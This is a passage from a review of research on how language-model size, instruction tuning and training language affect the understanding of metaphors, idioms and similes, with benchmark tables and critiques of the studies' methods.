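Larger models did better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedia-style passages, although these and the news reports are all natural texts. As the largest model trained, its surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but its fit fell from its peak by only 3% on the novel and by 24% on the news. Zhu and colleagues cannot tell whether genre caused the difference, because they had only one work of fiction. Their result is also a reason for caution about the metaphor studies, whose evidence for inverse scaling comes from a single corpus with two sets of labels.

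### Instruction tuning

In the study by Momen and colleagues, instruction tuning did not consistently bring models' surprisal closer to human judgments of novelty, as would be expected if it made models more like people in general. On natural text, it raised the correlations of the Llama models by up to .04 and lowered those of the Qwen models by about as much. On the constructed sets, it lowered the correlation in 9 of 12 comparisons, by as much as .14 for the largest Qwen.

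Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in reading times. Tuning tended to hurt the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models and to help the Falcon models. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, tuned models fell below the trend for base models that predicted text equally well. Prompts that asked for simple grammar or vocabulary helped, but the tuned models still did worse than small base models.

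Instruction tuning can distort a model's estimates of which words people usually write. A model can therefore get better at explaining metaphors while its surprisal becomes a worse predictor of how novel people find them.

### Fit to people and correct interpretation

A small model can match people more closely than a large one because it has learned less. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that a child has met at most 100 million English words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion. They give "spill the beans" as an example of an idiom whose last word is easy to predict. A large model has probably learned many more such idioms than any one reader, including some from unfamiliar dialects. It will assign low surprisal to last words that surprise the reader, so it will fit reading times less well.

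In larger models, the inner layers may also match human expectations better than the final layer does. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the output of an inner layer into word probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) did this with 21 models and found that inner layers of larger models fit human reading data at least as well as smaller models did. The finding that larger models predict reading times less accurately therefore depends partly on using only the last layer, as both metaphor studies did.

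Surprisal also can't separate a good metaphor from nonsense, since both put words where readers don't expect them. Momen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pedinotti and colleagues in which BERT gave novel metaphors low probabilities but did not clearly distinguish them from meaningless sentences. Lai's materials include a meaningless sentence for each word, but Momen and colleagues used only the two kinds of metaphor, so their results don't show whether larger models make this distinction better.

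The correlations of .453 for the smallest Pythia model and .312 for the largest measure how closely each model's word probabilities track people's novelty scores. They are not evidence that the smaller model is better at interpreting "arrested" when it describes water. Testing that requires asking each model for an interpretation and checking whether it is right.

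## Idioms in context and in other languages

A larger model may explain "kick the bucket" better than a smaller one only because it has memorized more of its training text. Researchers have tried to make memorization less useful by using idioms in their literal sense, changing the wording around a metaphor, and testing languages that are rare in the training text.

### The same idiom in both senses

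A decision that feels wrong goes "against the grain" figuratively, while a carpenter can literally sand wood against the grain. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, built a test called DICE from 402 English expressions that each appear in both senses. The model reads a sentence and labels the expression "literal" or "figurative". Because the expression is the same in both cases, the model must use the rest of the sentence as well as the idiom's meaning.

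In older tests, grammar often revealed whether a phrase was literal. "The bucket was kicked by him" sounds literal because few idioms keep their figurative meaning when reworded this way, and most literal examples in MAGPIE, the large idiom set that Phelps and colleagues used, alter the phrase in some way. Mi and colleagues kept the form fixed. GPT-4 wrote 2,349 literal sentences, and four annotators with university training in linguistics kept 1,033 in which the figurative sense had disappeared completely. The test adds an equal number of figurative sentences from MAGPIE and another existing set, so chance is 50%. There is no human baseline, but the annotators agreed almost perfectly on which sentences to keep (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so careful readers would probably get nearly all the literal ones right.

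The table gives zero-shot results in percent, averaged over three wordings of the prompt. The last three columns give the percentage of idioms, rather than sentences, for which the model correctly labeled every figurative sentence, every literal sentence, and every sentence.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | All figurative right | All literal right | Every sentence right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
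| Flan-T5 | 0.08 billion | 50.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.78 billion | 50.4 | 97.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 59.7 | 91.1 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 76.4 | 63.9 | 58.8 | 32.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 51.3 | 59.9 | 18.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 58.3 | 85.4 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 69.6 | 93.2 | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 76.9 | 77.9 | 48.8 | 33.8 |
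| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 87.0 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 88.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 84.3 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 48.6 |

Accuracy rose with size in every family, so the gain does not depend entirely on stored definitions. The gain was 18 points for Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters and 10 points for Llama 3 from 8 to 70 billion. From 70 to 405 billion it was only 1.5 points, well within the variation between prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 7 points, so the newer release made more difference to accuracy than a ninefold difference in size.

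The Llama 3 models improved with size almost entirely on literal sentences. The 8-billion-parameter version tended to label any familiar idiom figurative, while the 405-billion-parameter version did about equally well on literal and figurative uses. The smaller Flan-T5 models gave almost every sentence the same label. *Lexical-Semantic Resources as a Culture-Aware Basis for Benchmarking and Evaluation of LLMs* (Norman, Nimb and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in Danish. When asked whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, GPT-3.5 answered "different senses" for nearly every word that had only one sense.

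Adding a solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 89.7% but cut the largest Flan-T5's from 76.4% to 52.8%. With the example, the three Llama 2 models scored 61.2%, 59.4% and 58.7% from smallest to largest, so the larger ones no longer did better. The larger Llama 3 models still did, with scores of 77.6%, 87.3% and 89.5% in the same order.

Mi and colleagues treat the drop from the accuracy column to the last column as a sign that models rely on shallow cues. Much of the drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring. An idiom has about five sentences on average, so if errors fell at random, the largest Llama would get every sentence right for 0.885⁵, or 54%, of the idioms, and the 8-billion-parameter version for 27%. They actually scored 60% and 34%. A person who labeled 95% of the sentences correctly would score about 77% by the same calculation. The small models' preference for one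 label is better evidence that they make weak use of context.

### Common idioms and probable sentences

If models relied mainly on memory, they should do better on idioms that appeared more often in their training data. Mi and colleagues estimated each idiom's frequency from 52 billion words of English web text and analyzed only idioms with fewer than 100,000 occurrences. In nine of the 13 models, overall accuracy had no consistent relationship with frequency.

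This was because, as expressions became more common, the models got better at spotting their literal uses and worse at spotting their figurative ones. If the models were simply recalling definitions, we would expect the reverse, since a model that had often seen "kick the bucket" used to mean dying should label it figurative more readily. Mi and colleagues suggest that models have seen common expressions in both senses and fall back on the literal one when the context is hard to use. The frequency counts may also contribute, because phrases with an everyday literal meaning appear more often in web text.

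The Llama models did better on sentences they assigned a higher probability, especially literal ones. For the Flan-T5 models, this link was absent or reversed. Familiar-sounding sentences are therefore easier for some models, and the literal and figurative halves of DICE differ in how familiar they sound. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones came from existing collections and average 28.

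### Shared words and sentence length

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri based their doubts about high metaphor scores on sentence length and shared wording. They measured shared wording with the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. The table shows the results for their best model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters.

| Data set | Distance between the sentences | Tokens per sentence | Accuracy |
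|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6.1 | 7.3 | 95.4% |
| IMPLI | 12.4 | 9.1 | 95.0% |
| FLUTE | 23.6 | 8.7 | 87.5% |
| Fig-QA | 27.3 | 7.0 | 85.2% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101.4 | 16.0 | 90.5% |

In the first four data sets, accuracy falls as the sentences become less alike. The sentences in Meta4XNLI share the least wording, because they come from ordinary text instead of having one word swapped, but the model did better on them than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Sentence length explains accuracy even less well, because Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score.

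Shared wording alone also does not determine the answer. Figurative-NLI pairs "The company released him after many years of service" with two sentences, one that replaces "released" with "fired" and one that replaces it with "hired". A program that answered "yes" whenever the wording was similar would therefore be right half the time. The similarity makes the question easier by narrowing it to a single word, but the model still has to interpret "released" correctly in that sentence.

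The researchers' literal rewrites were longer and shared less wording with the sentence under test, and Qwen 72B lost between 1 and 7 points on them. Some of the loss came from faulty rewrites, such as one that turned "She was Chanel's muse for seven years" into a statement that she had worked as a model. Being a model does not make someone a muse, so Qwen's answer of "no" was sensible, but the answer key listed "yes".

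Meta4XNLI is the best of the five sets for testing whether larger models do better on natural wording. When given detailed instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.3% and the 70-billion-parameter one 88.0%, while Gemma's accuracy rose from 79.9% at 4 billion parameters to 91.0% at 27 billion. Qwen gained only 0.7 points from 7 to 72 billion parameters because the smaller model already scored 89.8%. There is no human baseline, and if the three original labels were equally common, a model that always answered "no" would score about 67%.

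### Changed words and word order

In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much seven models respond to single words instead of whole sentences. The models included Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two DeepSeek models with 671 billion each. The study cannot isolate the effect of size because the models came from several developers and most of their sizes are unpublished.

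In one experiment, models suggested 20 replacements for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. For "The council appealed by case stated", a literal replacement might be "petitioned". An item scored 100 if the two lists shared a word, and otherwise it scored the similarity of the closest pair. Average scores ranged from 65 to 82, and Ye and colleagues infer that word associations often stay the same whatever the context. However, high scores are easy to get, because one shared word out of 20 is enough for 100. People who knew what "appealed" means would probably repeat a word too, but the experiment did not include people. Ye and colleagues accept that the overlap does not prove that models ignore context.

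In another experiment, researchers changed the sentences and asked models whether each one contained a metaphor. When they replaced the key word with a near-synonym of the wrong grammatical type, as in "The council complainant by case stated", all seven models reported metaphors more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 28.7% to 46.4%, and GPT-4's from 34.7% to 43.7%. The models may therefore mistake odd grammar for figurative language. The comparison is loose because only 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences had such a replacement. The low scores on the original sentences are less worrying than they look because most of the metaphors are so conventional that many readers would also miss them.

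The most striking result probably comes from a flaw in the test. Ye and colleagues gave the models Fig-QA sentences with four options, the right paraphrase and three versions of the opposite meaning. The models scored between 46.0% and 51.7%, which Ye and colleagues call near chance, but chance with four options is 25%. GPT-4o scored 50.9%, although it had matched people on the two-option version. Scores close to 50% for models as different as Llama 8B and GPT-4o suggest an error in how the test was built. For example, if the answer key had been wrong for one sentence of each Fig-QA pair, even a perfect model would have scored 50%.

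These studies show that wording affects scores, so comparing accuracy across tests is risky. They do not show that word overlap or odd grammar produced the scores above 90% on Fig-QA, whose paired sentences share the same two options.

### Similes and idioms in twelve languages

Other languages are a harder test of recall, because models are trained on far less text in most of them. Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models*, tested small and large versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 on two-option questions. The simile questions follow Fig-QA's format, with 200 per language. The idiom questions put a saying into a short conversation. In one, a speaker who wants to borrow a pen is asked to lend a notebook and replies "Fair exchange is no robbery". The question is whether the speaker will lend the notebook.

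Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for the smaller and then the larger model. A dash means the study had no such questions in that language.

| Language | Similes, Qwen2 (7 → 72 billion) | Similes, Llama 3.1 (8 → 70 billion) | Idioms, Qwen2 | Idioms, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.1 → 93.6 | 76.1 → 91.3 | 92.5 → 98.1 | 87.8 → 97.5 |
| Indonesian | 59.0 → 89.3 | 64.3 → 89.0 | 85.3 → 91.7 | 71.1 → 89.5 |
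| Persian | 57.6 → 85.5 | 65.8 → 85.1 | 84.1 → 94.3 | 75.6 → 92.4 |
| Hindi | 53.0 → 63.5 | 53.3 → 65.5 | – | – |
| Swahili | 50.8 → 61.8 | 52.0 → 69.3 | – | – |
| Javanese | 50.1 → 57.3 | 50.1 → 66.9 | – | – |
| Sundanese | 43.5 → 54.8 | 45.6 → 59.3 | – | – |
| Kannada | 49.1 → 46.5 | 40.3 → 49.3 | – | – |
| Chinese | – | – | 87.8 → 97.9 | 81.5 → 94.2 |
| German | – | – | 86.2 → 93.9 | 75.9 → 94.3 |
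| Russian | – | – | 84.5 → 93.3 | 77.8 → 91.4 |
| Bangla (Bengali) | – | – | 65.9 → 89.6 | 66.3 → 83.8 |
| Average | 53.5 → 69.0 | 55.9 → 71.9 | 83.7 → 94.1 | 76.5 → 91.8 |

The larger models gained most on similes in English, Indonesian and Persian, and least in languages with little text online. In Kannada, neither large model did better than guessing. Persian may look easier than it is, because GPT-4o drafted the similes before native speakers corrected them.

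In Khoshtab and colleagues' results, the larger models removed about two-thirds of the smaller models' errors on idioms and only about a third on similes. The paper reports that size helped less with idioms than with similes, which is true in percentage points, but the small models had less room to improve on idioms. The biggest gain on idioms was in Bangla, where Qwen2's score rose by 24 points.

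The researchers conclude that idiom questions of this kind are close to saturation in many languages, because strong models have been trained on the idioms and their meanings. The conversations also help, since a reader who had never seen "Fair exchange is no robbery" could guess from the words "fair exchange" that the notebook will change hands. Without a human baseline, it is unclear how far the best scores are from people's.

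The researchers then made 60 of the Persian idiom questions harder by offering the idiom's literal meaning as the wrong answer. For example, the idiom "water does not drip from someone's hand" means that the person is very stingy. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by about 8 points, or roughly four questions, too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

*DAMETA* (Schneidermann, Nimb and colleagues, 2026) used such wrong answers on a larger scale. Its Danish test has 900 sentences, each with one correct paraphrase and three wrong ones: a literal reading, a different figurative reading and a contradiction. When the prompt told the seven models that the word was a metaphor, their most common error was choosing the wrong figurative reading. Without that hint, it was choosing the literal one. The hint rules out the literal option, so some of this shift would happen even if the models understood the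 metaphors no better. People answered only 5% of the items, or about 45. The finding concerns prompts, so it can't be used to tell whether larger models make fewer errors of either kind.

On similes, step-by-step prompting helped the smaller models most. Khoshtab and colleagues gave each model a solved example with its reasoning and asked it to reason in the same way. Average accuracy rose by about 5 points for Qwen2 7B and 6 for Llama 8B, compared with 2 for each of the larger models. On English similes, Qwen2 7B gained 18 points. On idioms, the prompt lowered Qwen2 7B's average by 2 points, while both larger models gained about 1. Reasoning can help a model work out a comparison, but it cannot supply the meaning of a saying the model never learned. Some of the gains may also come from the example in the prompt rather than the reasoning.

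### Explaining Bangla idioms

Models can score high on two-option questions about idioms and still explain them very poorly. In *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*, Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) collected 10,361 Bangla idioms and asked 30 models to explain 100 of them in their own words, without a surrounding sentence. Five Bangla specialists graded each answer from 0 to 5, with 0 for a complete misunderstanding, 1 for only the literal meaning and 5 for a precise and complete meaning. Fifteen Bangladeshi students, six in high school and nine at university, took the same test without internet access and averaged 83.4% of the points.

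No model reached 50%. The table gives the two best models and those that allow some comparison by size.

| Model | Parameters | Points out of 500 | Full marks | Zero marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not published | 238 | 38 idioms | 46 idioms |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not published | 193 | 30 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 billion | 161 | 22 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 109 billion | 108 | 12 | 71 |
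| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 81 | 6 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 68 | 8 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 36 | 3 | 85 |
| Students (average) | | 417 | | |

Sakhawat and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but they are shares of the available points. Gemini scored 47.6% by explaining 38 of the 100 idioms perfectly and earning partial credit on 16 more. It failed completely on the remaining 46. The sample is small, and the spread of Gemini's marks gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Its true score could therefore be slightly above 50%, but the students' 83.4% is outside that range. Experts picked the 100 idioms for being common but subtle, so the scores apply only to that kind of idiom, not to the whole collection.

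The researchers find no relationship between size and score. Their main example is that Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama, but Google does not publish Gemini's size, and the two models differ in training. In both pairs of Meta models, the larger one scored higher. Neither gap is conclusive on 100 idioms, and the Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models come from different releases. It is safer to conclude that size made some difference, but that even the largest of these models did not come close to the students' scores.

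Khoshtab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B answered 83.8% of Bangla idiom questions correctly, while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B earned 7% of the points on this test. The idioms differed, but the tasks differed more, since the models on this test had neither a conversation nor two answer options to help them.

### Choosing the right idiom in Egyptian Arabic

Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, tested whether models can both understand and use idioms. Their data set, Kinayat, has 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a 1949 book. For the main comparison, they chose 150 familiar idioms and gave 22 models three two-option tasks. In the first, models picked an idiom's correct explanation. In the second, they did the same but also saw a sentence containing the idiom. In the third, they picked which of two idioms fitted a sentence. GPT-4.1 drafted the sentences,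 and a native speaker changed or replaced about half of them.

| Model | Parameters | Explanation | Explanation, with a sentence | Idiom for a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 60.0% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 88.7% | 96.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 78.7% | 89.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 81.3% | 95.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 77.3% | 86.7% | 52.7% |
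| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 84.0% | 96.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 82.0% | 92.7% | 71.3% |
| Aya Expanse | 8 billion | 65.3% | 84.7% | 56.0% |
| Aya Expanse | 32 billion | 84.7% | 94.0% | 75.3% |
| ALLaM (built for Arabic) | 7 billion | 85.3% | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Average of all 22 models | | 78.5% | 89.2% | 64.5% |

On average, models were 14 points less accurate at choosing an idiom than at choosing an explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the idiom task, scored 95.3% on explanations and 85.3% on idioms. Attia and colleagues conclude that using an idiom is harder for models than understanding it, which is plausible, but the tasks also differ in their wrong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations without seeing the idioms, whereas a person picked each wrong idiom as a plausible alternative. Without human scores on both tasks, it is unclear how much of the gap comes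 from the skill being harder and how much from the options being harder.

Model size was more closely related to using idioms than to understanding them. In every family, larger models chose idioms more accurately, with the largest version scoring 9 to 19 points above the smallest. Across all models, parameter count accounted for 60% of the variation in scores on the idiom task but only 27% on the explanation task. Each idiom score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the consistent pattern across families is stronger evidence than any single gap.

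Models scored lower here too when asked for explanations. Other models graded their explanations of the Egyptian idioms from 1 to 5. The average was 2.19, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 2.93. People gave a sample of 220 explanations slightly lower scores than the model graders did, averaging 1.94 against 2.15.

### Missing text and missing parameters

Models may do poorly outside English because they have read too little of a language or because they are too small to learn its rarer expressions from what they have read. In the Kinayat study, Attia and colleagues tested how much wording the models had memorized by removing the last word of proverbs and asking the models to supply it. On average, the models completed 75% of the English proverbs but only 11% of the Arabic ones. However, they chose the right explanation for 87% of the Arabic proverbs, close to the 91% for English, so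 they did not need to know a proverb word for word to pick its meaning from two options. Arabic proverbs often exist in several dialect versions, so the completion test may understate what the models had memorized.

Translation experiments provide good evidence that a lack of training text in a language matters. Khoshtab and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 similes in seven languages other than English and the same similes translated into English, with step-by-step prompts both times. Translation raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 76.3%, and accuracy in Kannada from 53.0% to 70.5%. The model had the same number of parameters throughout, so part of the shortfall came from its weaker grasp of those languages. It scored 91.6% on the original English similes, and the remaining gap may be due to translation errors and comparisons that make sense only in one culture.

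Training a model for a particular language can also help nearly as much as making it larger. In choosing explanations of the Egyptian idioms, ALLaM scored 25 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, while a ninefold increase in parameters within the Llama family added 29 points. But two other Arabic models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, scored below 60%, so training for Arabic does not guarantee such a gain.

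Size still matters within a model family trained on much the same text. Qwen2 72B scored 24 points higher than Qwen2 7B on Bangla idioms, which suggests that the larger model learned more from the same limited text. But neither family scored above chance on Kannada similes, even at larger sizes. There seems to be a minimum amount of training text below which extra size brings no measurable improvement. Even a model with 405 billion parameters got under 14% of the points for its Bangla explanations, which is consistent with such a minimum.

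This account remains provisional because none of these studies trained models that differed only in the amount of Bangla or Arabic in their training data. The Bangla and DAMETA scores are also not a reliable guide to the strongest models at the end of 2026. Sakhawat and colleagues published their Bangla results in 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Schneidermann and colleagues presented DAMETA in May 2026.
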